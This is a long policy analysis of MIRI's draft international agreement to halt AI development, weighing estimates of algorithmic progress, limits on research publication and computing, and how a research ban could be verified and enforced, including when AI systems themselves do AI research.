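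Conferences have adopted a mild version of this. In 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to fill in a checklist on harmful uses and safeguards for releasing high-risk models. Authors could answer "no" if they explained why. The International Conference on Machine Learning required a statement of a paper's wider impact, but let authors use a stock sentence if the only consequences were those of advancing the field. That sentence could be used for a paper on a more efficient optimizer, which is the kind of research that worries MIRI most.

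The large AI companies' safety policies deal mainly with when to release a model and how to protect its weights. The companies also keep many training methods secret, but largely for commercial reasons.

A stronger norm would be to publish safety results freely and hold back results that mainly make AI more capable. MIRI's own 2018 policy was stricter, since it kept most safety work private as well. Funders could encourage the norm by funding safety work but not capabilities work. The norm would need no new government powers, and the people who understood the work best would decide what to withhold. Aschenbrenner's favourite historical example is a case of this kind of restraint. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, which suggested that it would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly,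 had no published result to check against, and turned to heavy water instead.

Fermi and Szilard, though, belonged to a small field and were working during a war. AI researchers are far more numerous, disagree about the danger and build their careers on publishing. Barnett reports that frontier AI companies and smaller groups still publish research on efficient distributed training. The companies have ordinary reasons to want this research, such as using several data centres at once. If nine teams hold back a method and the tenth publishes it, everyone has it. Restraint might still slow progress by leaving fewer people working on such methods, but it can't keep a particular discovery secret for long.

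Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that voluntary measures won't be enough, because companies and governments have too much to gain by breaking them. They still see a use for voluntary coordination before governments are ready to sign a treaty.

### How the proposals compare

MIRI's plan also has gaps. Barnett, of MIRI, warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers will be far less effective if AI systems learn to do AI research by themselves. The table compares MIRI's plan with the alternatives.

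| Proposal | What people may research | What they may publish | Who decides | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Anything | Anything | Authors and their employers | Anyone with enough chips using a dangerous method |
| Voluntary restraint | Anything | Whatever they choose to release, perhaps in stages | Authors, employers and conferences | Researchers who disagree about the danger or gain by publishing |
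| Limits on computing alone | Almost anything that fits under the cap | Anything | Governments, with experts revising the cap | Better algorithms that make small training runs dangerous |
| Secrecy for national advantage | Anything, inside secure companies or a national project | Nothing that would give a rival an important advantage | Companies and one country's security agencies | That country building superintelligence, or rivals finding the same methods |
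| MIRI's draft agreement | Anything not Banned, with monitoring of Controlled work | Anything not Banned, with Controlled work open to review | An international agency, with the United States and China each holding a veto | Secret research, discoveries that officials don't recognise as dangerous, and research by AI systems |

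## Would the limits slow AI progress?

MIRI's case for restricting research assumes that algorithms improve fast enough to make any fixed limit on training ineffective, and that governments could slow this improvement. There is good evidence that algorithms improve that fast, although estimates of the rate differ by about a factor of ten. Whether restrictions would slow the improvement depends heavily on whether they cover the research itself or only its publication.

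### How fast the required computing falls

MIRI's figure of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The study used results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the next word in standard collections of text.

Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error L to its size and its training data:

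L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants. The error falls as N or D grows, but never below E. Ho and colleagues treated better methods as extra resources, so the same N and D count for more each year. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, which let them convert the yearly gain into FLOP.

They compared about 90 versions of this model and chose one that predicted results well on data it had not been fitted to. The chosen version implied that the FLOP needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to about 14 months), or falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year. They also found that growth in computing had improved models more than better algorithms had.

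The estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. It is also less certain than the interval suggests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the study's authors, gives an interval of 1.5x to 64x per year using updated data. The essay also acknowledges a serious objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill. The study's model falsely assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date, and correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

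Most later estimates are higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher measured the yearly fall in the FLOP needed to reach various levels of ability. The median was 16x a year. Taking other evidence into account, he expected about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. This method is simple but can give badly wrong results when it uses few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a gain of more than 200 million times a year.

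The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of 10x a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Its author says the guess might change from one day to the next.

Part of the gain in training efficiency comes from better data, and Article VIII of the draft agreement leaves it unclear whether that is covered. At 10x a year, training would have become a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs are not very different. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data explains most of the improvement. Developers now filter their text heavily and use other models to write much of it. If Millidge is right, a ban that covered only algorithms would miss most of the progress.

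Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, makes the high estimates look more alarming than they are. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, but estimates of training FLOP usually leave out the teacher's compute. Distillation can copy an existing ability with little compute. A halt is mainly meant to keep developers from going past the best existing model, and distillation doesn't by itself let them do that.

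### Why a falling price is a different thing

In September 2026, Roodman and Bye reported for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13x a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). They looked for the cheapest way to reach set scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

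The price of using a finished model depends on how many operations the model needs for each word, how many words it writes before answering, what the chips cost and how much profit the seller takes. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after that level first appears, at a rate of 75x a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7x a year two years later. They suggest that sellers can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

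The price can even fall while training FLOP rises. Suppose a developer replaces a model of 100 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion word fragments, with one of 25 billion weights that needs 10 trillion fragments to reach the same score. The new model costs about a quarter as much to run. But by the 6 × N × D rule, training it takes 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^24, so it would exceed the draft agreement's limit by more than the old one did.

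*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these influences and finds that prices fall 5x to 10x a year, with about 3x remaining after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that figure alongside the estimate by Ho and colleagues and a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three numbers are close, but they support one another less than they seem to, because one is for running models and another is for pre-training them.

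So the 13x figure shouldn't replace MIRI's 3x in calculations about a training cap. But it matters to the halt because, if AI systems can do research, a falling price means the same chips can do more of it.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, mostly at MIT, question whether steady invention explains the trend at all. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they removed the improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two.

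The improvements also saved less together than multiplying their individual savings predicted. Including the switch to the transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7x over an LSTM, the kind of network most language researchers used before. The actual gain was 7.9x. A ban on many small improvements would therefore delay AI by less than multiplying their separate gains suggests.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended the two trends to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and estimated that switching to the transformer cut the computing needed at that scale by a factor of 352, before later refinements.

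Another large gain came from changing how developers divided their computing between model size and data. A 2020 OpenAI paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any increase in computing on bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers should increase size and data in equal proportion. The two recommendations give similar results for small models but increasingly different ones for larger models.

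Together, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total they reconstructed averages 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. For models trained with only 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved 20x in a decade, less than chips did.

The results depend on a very long extrapolation. As the Epoch AI essay points out, the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs used less than 10^17. The study also did not measure the effects of better data or later stages of training.

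The table compares the main estimates. A hundredfold reduction in compute would bring a training run from 10^24 FLOP, the level the draft agreement prohibits, down to 10^22 FLOP, where developers need no approval.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in FLOP | Time to a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, without better data | 2.1x | 6.2 years |
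| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 4.7 years |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10x | 2 years |
| MIRI (Scher's expectation) | Catching up with existing abilities | 20x | 1.5 years |

Even the slowest of these rates would make a fixed cap ineffective within a decade, so MIRI is right that a cap can't last for decades if progress continues as before. But Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt that progress would continue at the same pace under a cap. The computing used for notable models grew about 4.1x a year, and a large part of the measured gain may have come from running the same few inventions at ever larger scale, which a cap would prevent.

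*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows the difference with a simple model. The usual assumption is that capability C equals the quality of algorithms A times training compute T:

C = A × T

In that case, doubling A always doubles C. An extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only if there is enough computing to use them. If computing (T) stays at 10, raising the quality of algorithms (A) from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. If the world works anything like this model, a cap on computing would also limit the gains from better algorithms.

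The same paper offers a less reassuring explanation, that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they had more computing every year. A cap would give them a strong reason to look for methods that work well at smaller scale, as Aguirre expects companies to do. Past research took place while budgets were growing rapidly, so it can't establish what the same researchers would find with fixed budgets.

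Scale-dependence also offers less protection than it might seem to against someone with a small illegal cluster, who could still complete a large training run by taking longer. A two-year run on such a cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP, about 77 times the 2023 scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate enormous gains.

### How much progress passes through publication

Google and DeepMind published the two inventions that dominate the MIT group's reconstruction, the transformer and a recipe for dividing computing, but each could have kept its invention secret. Other laboratories would probably have found the recipe within a few years, since it came from careful measurement. It is harder to guess how long they would have taken to find the transformer. The case also shows how secrecy can harm the field itself, because DeepMind's paper corrected a mistaken recipe that an earlier public paper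 had spread.

The leading companies now publish much less about how they train their models. OpenAI left the model's size, training compute, data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months to publish generative AI papers it considered strategic. Outsiders often have to estimate even the training compute of recent closed models.

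Several Chinese laboratories have published their methods, and DeepSeek-R1 shows how much that can matter. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of its reasoning models, but did not publish the training method. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1's weights with a paper explaining how it had trained a model to reason, largely by rewarding answers that a program could check. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, for about $30 of computing.

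OpenAI's secrecy therefore kept the method from its strongest competitors for about four months. After DeepSeek published, other researchers could start using it almost at once. (The Berkeley model was nowhere near as capable as R1. The method had spread, but the ability to use it at scale had not.)

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, worked out an approach similar to DeepSeek's for its Kimi k1.5 model and published it in the same week. Knowing that o1 worked probably helped both teams, since it gave them reason to think that training a model to reason was worth the effort. A rule against publishing methods would not hide the fact that a model works unless companies also stopped releasing products.

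The gap between open and closed models is another rough measure of how fast abilities spread. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the gap is only a few months. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

The developers of open models work with far less hardware than the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined. It examines whether distillation and talent could make up the difference. Neither would depend on the leading companies publishing anything, because a team can distil a closed model by training on its answers and can hire people who already know the methods.

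Abilities spread within a few months even though the leaders already keep most of their training methods secret, so the lag doesn't measure how much publication contributes. A publication limit would mainly restrict the companies and academics who still publish, and it would matter most to people who can't hire experts or rediscover the methods themselves.

### Whether new ideas need large experiments

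Limits on chips might slow algorithmic research enough without any rule on the research itself, if researchers need large clusters to find better algorithms. Barnett's study of 36 innovations suggests they often don't, since about half would have fit under a compute cap no larger than GPT-2's training run. But he counted the compute used in the experiments that introduced an idea, and finding out whether a method matters can take much more compute than inventing it.

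Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing would make it harder to discover new methods as well as to use them. For example, at the model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues tested, the Chinchilla recipe had little advantage over theirs, so a team restricted to small models would have had little reason to switch. Some algorithms may even hurt small models but help large ones.

Small experiments can mislead researchers. The Epoch AI essay cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Other ideas would have done little for weak models. For example, training GPT-2 to reason probably wouldn't have helped it much.

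A chip cap would slow the search for better methods at the frontier, but by less than it might appear. Under the draft agreement, researchers could still run experiments far larger than those in the transformer paper without approval. Someone trying to evade the cap would only need methods that work at the scale of the illegal run, not at 10^26 FLOP.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a simple formula for the balance between people and computing. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it:

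software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes the work of both people and AI systems, and research compute is the compute they use for experiments. If a cap reduced research compute by 90% and labour stayed the same, progress would continue at 10^−0.45, or about 35%, of its former speed. This large slowdown would only postpone the failure of a fixed cap.

The exponents are assumptions about a company with plenty of labour and computing, and they may not hold after such a large cut. In the formula, extra labour can also make up for any shortage of computing. If some ideas can't be tested without a large cluster, a cap would slow progress more than the formula predicts.

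### AI systems that do AI research

Scher and colleagues wrote the draft agreement in 2025, hoping to halt progress before AI systems could automate AI research. They cited forecasters whose median dates for such automation ranged from 2028 to 2033. By late 2026, AI was already speeding up research inside at least one leading company.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively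 attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The figure of two is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that the estimate drops to 1.4x if the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to improve on than messier work. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

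Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". MIRI gives nearly the same reason for restricting publication, although Anthropic also has a commercial reason to slow its rivals. The redactions show how little a company now has to publish to make progress. They also mean that outsiders must take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

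Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes the cause. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments. He calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once that extra computing is counted.

Under Tadepalli's formula, Anthropic would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double the speed of progress with a fixed amount of research compute. If it doubled its research compute too, twice as much labour would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours regulations that restrict research compute. Such limits would hold back AI systems doing research as well as human researchers, because both need to run experiments.

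METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

AI systems that do research could keep accelerating progress without more computing power if doubling all the research ever done more than doubles the efficiency of algorithms. Estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The Epoch AI essay leans toward the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent a runaway acceleration, but it still gives about a 15% chance to a roughly 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. A FLOP cap would be very unlikely to remain effective after a gain that large.

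### What a publication limit alone would do

A rule against publishing new methods, with no limit on research or chips, would do little to slow the leading companies. They already keep their most valuable methods secret, and their AI systems can use an unpublished method as easily as their staff can. They might slow down a little because they could no longer learn from academics and Chinese competitors. Anyone using the companies' products could still learn that a new ability was possible.

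The limits would slow weaker developers more than stronger ones. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 lasted only about four months, partly because DeepSeek was free to publish what it found. If the limits had also bound DeepSeek, each new team would have had to find the method itself. A well-funded company might still need only months, while someone with 16 chips and no research staff might never find it.

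Restricting publication would be useful alongside a chip cap when the main worry is a small group training a model in secret, because the group would no longer learn of every improvement. It would be much less useful against a government or a large company with its own researchers.

Even this benefit would shrink if companies could keep releasing new models with open weights. Outsiders would get the abilities without needing the methods, and could distil the models or study how they work. The draft agreement would prevent this by stopping large training runs, which a publication limit alone would not do.

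### What a full research ban would do

A ban on the research itself would cover work inside companies, where most of the important progress now seems to happen. For illustration, the table assumes that a ban removes 90% of research labour and a chip cap removes 90% of research compute. It uses Greenblatt's formula to estimate roughly how long algorithms would then take to improve a hundredfold, starting from either the rate MIRI uses or the Epoch AI essay's best guess.

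| Policy | If algorithms now improve 3x a year | If algorithms now improve 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 years | 2 years |
| Chip cap alone | 12 years | 6 years |
| Research ban alone | 15 years | 7 years |
| Both | 42 years | 20 years |

On these assumptions, neither measure alone would sustain a halt for decades, but the two together might. This supports MIRI's claim that governments would need both for a long halt. It also supports Aguirre's view that limits on computing could be enough for a shorter one.

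Progress under a ban may be less steady than the averages suggest. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of it comes from rare design changes, algorithms might barely improve for ten years and then jump. The ban would make a jump less likely in any given year, because fewer people would be looking for one and fewer would have the computing power to recognise it. But it couldn't guarantee a gradual decline that officials would see coming.

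AI systems that can do research are a bigger problem for the calculation. The ban saves time only by reducing the total amount of research that people and machines do, but the draft would let people keep running existing models. If those who defied the ban used AI to do ten times as much research as they could alone, they would make up for all the lost labour, and only the shortage of computing would still slow them. In 2025, this was mostly a worry about future models. The models that companies released in 2026 can already do some of this work, and each better one released before a halt would make the ban less effective.

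## Could a research ban be checked and enforced?

A research ban can slow AI only if most researchers obey it. Governments also need a way to tell whether their rivals are obeying, or each will suspect the others of continuing the research in secret. Articles IX to XII of the draft agreement set out how countries would police their own researchers, check on one another and respond to violations.

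### Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers

Under Article IX, each country would create or designate an agency to deal with its own researchers. The agency would keep in contact with people whose work comes close to Restricted Research, so that they know what the rules cover. It would also punish violations and collect reports of accidental discoveries. Each country would choose its own penalties, as long as they were proportionate and strong enough to deter violations. Scher thinks they could plausibly include prison. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating a researcher's deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

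The Research Controls division would develop the international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do Restricted Research or now work close to it. Each interviewee's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The division could also track where these people work, since other countries would want to know the reason if a dozen specialists in training methods all left for unexplained government jobs.

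The United States and China could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations. OpenAI, for example, could keep selling access to its existing models while foreign auditors in its offices checked that it wasn't developing better ones. Scher suggests using AI to scan such a company's code, experiment logs and documents. The scanner could report only that a file seems to contain a new training method, so foreign auditors would not have to read trade secrets. They would still need to know that the company had scanned everything and that nobody had fooled the scanner.

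Checking training code against the AI Technique Whitelist could also expose research done elsewhere, because people who discovered a method on a small hidden cluster would want to use it in a large data centre to get the most out of it. The check would miss a method both developed and used on hidden chips.

Article X relies heavily on whistleblowers. It would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations in good faith, along with relatives who help them or are at risk. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from speaking, forbid retaliation, and offer them asylum and safe travel. MIRI considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest measures to introduce, since it needs no new technology. Scher would also offer rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects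 and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft doesn't include payments. Scher and colleagues worry that governments might see such rewards as paying citizens to betray their own country.

A government with credible evidence about a suspicious site could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another country could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

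However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its initial members would be the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. A refusal would look suspicious, but the draft's strongest form of inspection would in effect be voluntary for them. The host would also have a say in choosing the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, gives members no right to refuse an inspection, although Scher notes that no country has ever used the convention's version.

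### Sanctions first, force last

Under Article XI of the draft, a country accused of a violation by another country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions." The consensus rule would presumably let the United States and China block these findings against themselves too.

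Under Article XII, a country could take Protective Actions without the council's permission if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build ASI in violation of the agreement's limits, including those on research. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it could sabotage computer systems, seize chips or attack data centres, even in a country that never joined. It would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

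Force is a poor way to stop research. An air strike can destroy a data centre, but people will still know the method, and three academics with a new algorithm may have no equipment worth attacking. The targets named in the article are all assets, such as chips and facilities, but they are only examples, so a final treaty should state clearly that researchers are not targets.

Scher and colleagues spell out the threat of force because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. That may be true for a small country building a large data centre. A US threat to bomb a site in China, a nuclear power, over suspected research would be much less credible, especially because evidence of research would usually be weaker than evidence of a data centre.

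### How many people governments would have to watch

MIRI thinks a research ban is enforceable partly because few people can do the most advanced work. Scher and colleagues put the number of people critical to frontier AI in the hundreds. They base this on a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power to develop a frontier model.

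They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors named in announcements or papers for six families of models: GPT-5 (470), Gemini 1.5 (1,135), Llama 3 (559), DeepSeek-V3 (199), Qwen3 (177) and Kimi K2 (168). They then nearly doubled the total of 2,708 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't give enough detail to count. The estimate is rough because companies have different rules about whom to credit and have kept hiring. But the lists contain names, so a new agency could use them to start identifying researchers.

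About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The estimate for people working in hardware is about a million, but it counts the entire workforces of ten companies, including Samsung (263,000) and Huawei (208,000). Most of those employees have nothing to do with designing AI chips, and Scher and colleagues think there may be only a few thousand crucial researchers. They estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, had 8 million users in April 2025, and about 4.8 million people have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course.

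The table shows how much the size of the group matters. It uses 300 for the "hundreds" of critical people and 10 million for the largest group, and assumes 250 working days a year.

| Group | People | Interviews per working day to see everyone once a year | People left if 99.9% obey | People left if 90% obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical to frontier AI | 300 | About 1 | Fewer than 1 | 30 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 20 | 5 | 500 |
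| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 280 | 70 | 7,000 |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | 1 million | 4,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge | 10 million | 40,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |

Governments could easily interview 5,000 people a year about their research, and with enough staff they could probably manage 70,000, but nobody could interview 10 million. Many of the 70,000 would be students or people working on something harmless.

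Interviews also produce false alarms. Scher suggests funding research on lie detection, while acknowledging that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening, and argues that even a weak signal can be a reason to look further. But suppose five of the 5,000 company researchers are breaking the rules, and a test catches four of them but wrongly flags 10% of honest people. Investigators would then have to find the four violators among about 500 innocent people.

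Who governments need to watch depends on which research they want to stop. If an improvement works only in very large models, they need to watch only the few thousand people at the top companies. But Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations he studied with less computing than eight H100s provide, and many academics can get that much. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable", because he knows of no reliable way to find all of them. To stop a completely new kind of AI, governments would need to watch the largest group, since almost anyone in it could develop one.

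Chip research is easier to check, even though it employs a million people. Chip designers depend on specialised software from a few companies, such as Synopsys and Cadence, and have to send their designs to one of a handful of advanced factories, which a few rogue engineers could hardly build for themselves. Inspectors could watch those companies and test the finished chips.

### Would 99.9% of people obey?

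Yudkowsky and Soares give the most optimistic estimate of how well a ban would work. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people, and they add that the rest would find it much harder to get funding.

That figure is a guess about people in general, most of whom would never have published an AI algorithm anyway. A ban's effect depends mainly on how many would stop among those who are both able and eager to do the work. If the same figure applied to the staff of the top AI companies, only five people would be left. Those who carried on would probably be unusually committed. Some might believe AI should replace humanity, and others might have a government protecting them, such as researchers in a secret state laboratory, who would have little reason to fear the local police.

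The last 0.1% of researchers also matter more for publication than for research. Five scattered researchers would probably make slow progress, but if one of them published a good method, everyone could read it. However, 70 people without salaries, colleagues or large clusters would have much less to publish than 70,000 do now.

In a more cautious informal estimate, which he calls speculative, Scher expects total effort on frontier research to fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. This estimate measures effort, so it can't be compared directly with a percentage of people. But it is more useful for judging the ban, because a few well-funded violators could account for much of the remaining effort.

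Suppose "effort" in Greenblatt's formula means labour, and research compute stays the same. Algorithms would then improve at about 28% of their former speed if 10% of the effort remained, and at about 8% if 1% remained. Given MIRI's rate of 3x a year before the ban, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take about 15 years with 10% of the effort and 53 years with 1%. So the ban might sustain a halt for decades without a chip cap, but only if enforcement worked nearly as well as in Scher's best case.

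### Small teams and published methods

Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work unnoticed on a new kind of AI, but argue that legal restrictions would still greatly hamper them and that governments would have to keep improving their detection methods. Scher adds that poorly funded groups will probably progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a new approach. This is a good argument about the average group, but it is less reassuring about the rare breakthrough, which is one of MIRI's main reasons for wanting a ban.

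Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to pursue underground research networks as seriously as they would pursue someone enriching uranium in a garage. Police investigating illegal enrichment can look for uranium and special equipment, but an algorithm may leave no physical trace until someone runs it. Scher points out that violators might give themselves away by publishing their results or organising events. By then, however, other people may have copied the method.

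The ban also can't undo earlier publications, so a secret project could start from methods in public papers and model weights people had already downloaded. Scher would therefore have companies protect the algorithms and data they still keep secret. He acknowledges that this would only delay a secret project at the start, since the project could still make its own discoveries. Protecting these secrets is also difficult, because an important algorithmic secret may consist of very little information.

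Limits on chips would reduce the damage from an illegal publication, because the Whitelist would keep the new method out of monitored data centres. The method would mainly help people with unmonitored chips, so its danger would depend on how many of those chips remained.

### Secret government programmes

A government can give researchers money, protection and a secure place to work, so a secret state programme could achieve much more than a small underground group. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large state programme, because it would need many experts and a lot of chips. They are less confident about military sites, where rivals may be unable to gather intelligence, and they hope whistleblowers would help there.

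Scher compares detecting secret AI research with earlier searches for secret weapons programmes and concludes that the research is probably harder to find. Data centres and chips are the only inputs that leave much of a physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably didn't exist yet, but warned that governments might build them once they understood the stakes. That risk is a strong reason to start tracking chips early, whatever governments decide about research.

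### Why the United States and China might agree

China has fewer AI chips than the United States, so better algorithms are one of its best ways to catch up. A critic could argue that China would never accept limits on research while it was behind on chips, because the limits would make the American lead permanent.

MIRI's general answer is that enemies cooperate when they face a worse enemy. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) points out that Britain and the Soviet Union fought together against Germany, and that China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. It describes a future in which one of the two powers is fairly confident that ASI would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. In most of its historical examples, the enemy already had an army in the field, whereas the threat from ASI is still a forecast. MIRI admits that people could reasonably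 object that this threat is neither clear nor external. MIRI observes that such coalitions last only as long as the threat. A successful halt might make ASI seem less urgent while the two countries still distrusted each other.

The draft agreement partly answers the objection about chips. China and the United States would have the same limit on training, and 100 H100s can reach it in about four months, so America's larger supply of chips would no longer let it train better models legally. Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, which could give China access to chips that US export controls now keep from it. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. If China's leaders trusted the agreement, they might gain more from the limit on American training than they lost from the limit on their own research.

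The restrictions on chip research would be harder for China to accept. Article VIII restricts advances in making AI chips, but it is unclear whether that covers a Chinese company trying to match what TSMC can already do. The United States could also veto sales of chip-making equipment. China might then have to depend on imported chips, which the United States could cut off if the agreement collapsed. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for permission to catch up, but a second advanced supply chain would make chips harder to track and would help China if it later withdrew.

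American leaders would have their own reasons to refuse. One reader of the draft asked why they wouldn't accuse China of trying to slow them down. Earlier in the same discussion, a member of MIRI's team, asked about withdrawal, had argued that countries outside the agreement would risk losing access to chips or having their AI projects disrupted, and that much would depend on how worried world leaders were. The threat of losing chips might persuade a smaller country, but it can't do much to persuade the United States and China, since they would be the ones enforcing it.

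### When AI systems do the research

Under Articles IX and X, governments would check compliance mostly by interviewing researchers, tracking their jobs and protecting those who report violations. The draft also assumed that the models of 2025 were too weak for people to advance research much by running them. AI systems now do a growing share of research at the leading companies, so governments can no longer rely on that assumption and would have to monitor how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues warned that such monitoring would be more expensive and might become impossible.

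According to Scher, a secret project needs both human experts and chips until models become good enough to replace the experts. After that, it needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, so governments could miss the project even if they knew where every leading researcher worked.

Whistleblowing also becomes less likely when a project needs fewer people. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 98%. With five people and AI systems doing most of the work, the chance is about 10%.

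The 99.9% estimate would also mean less. If a ban stopped 90% of human researchers, AI would have to make the rest ten times as productive to replace the lost labour, or a thousand times as productive if the ban stopped 99.9%. A very effective ban would therefore still help, but governments would also have to limit the computing power the remaining researchers could use.

Scher thinks that if AI systems do the research, closely monitoring them would raise fewer moral and legal objections than closely monitoring scientists. But people instruct these systems, so the monitoring records would include private conversations and companies' unpublished code. Scher would use software to check the records and involve human reviewers only when it found something suspicious.

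Many companies already scan how people use their models, for instance to catch attempts to make biological weapons. Scher thinks companies could fairly easily add AI research to the list of forbidden uses. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the monitoring covered every relevant chip. AI research can also look a lot like ordinary programming, since code that speeds up a common mathematical operation might be useful for weather forecasting, video games or training a language model.

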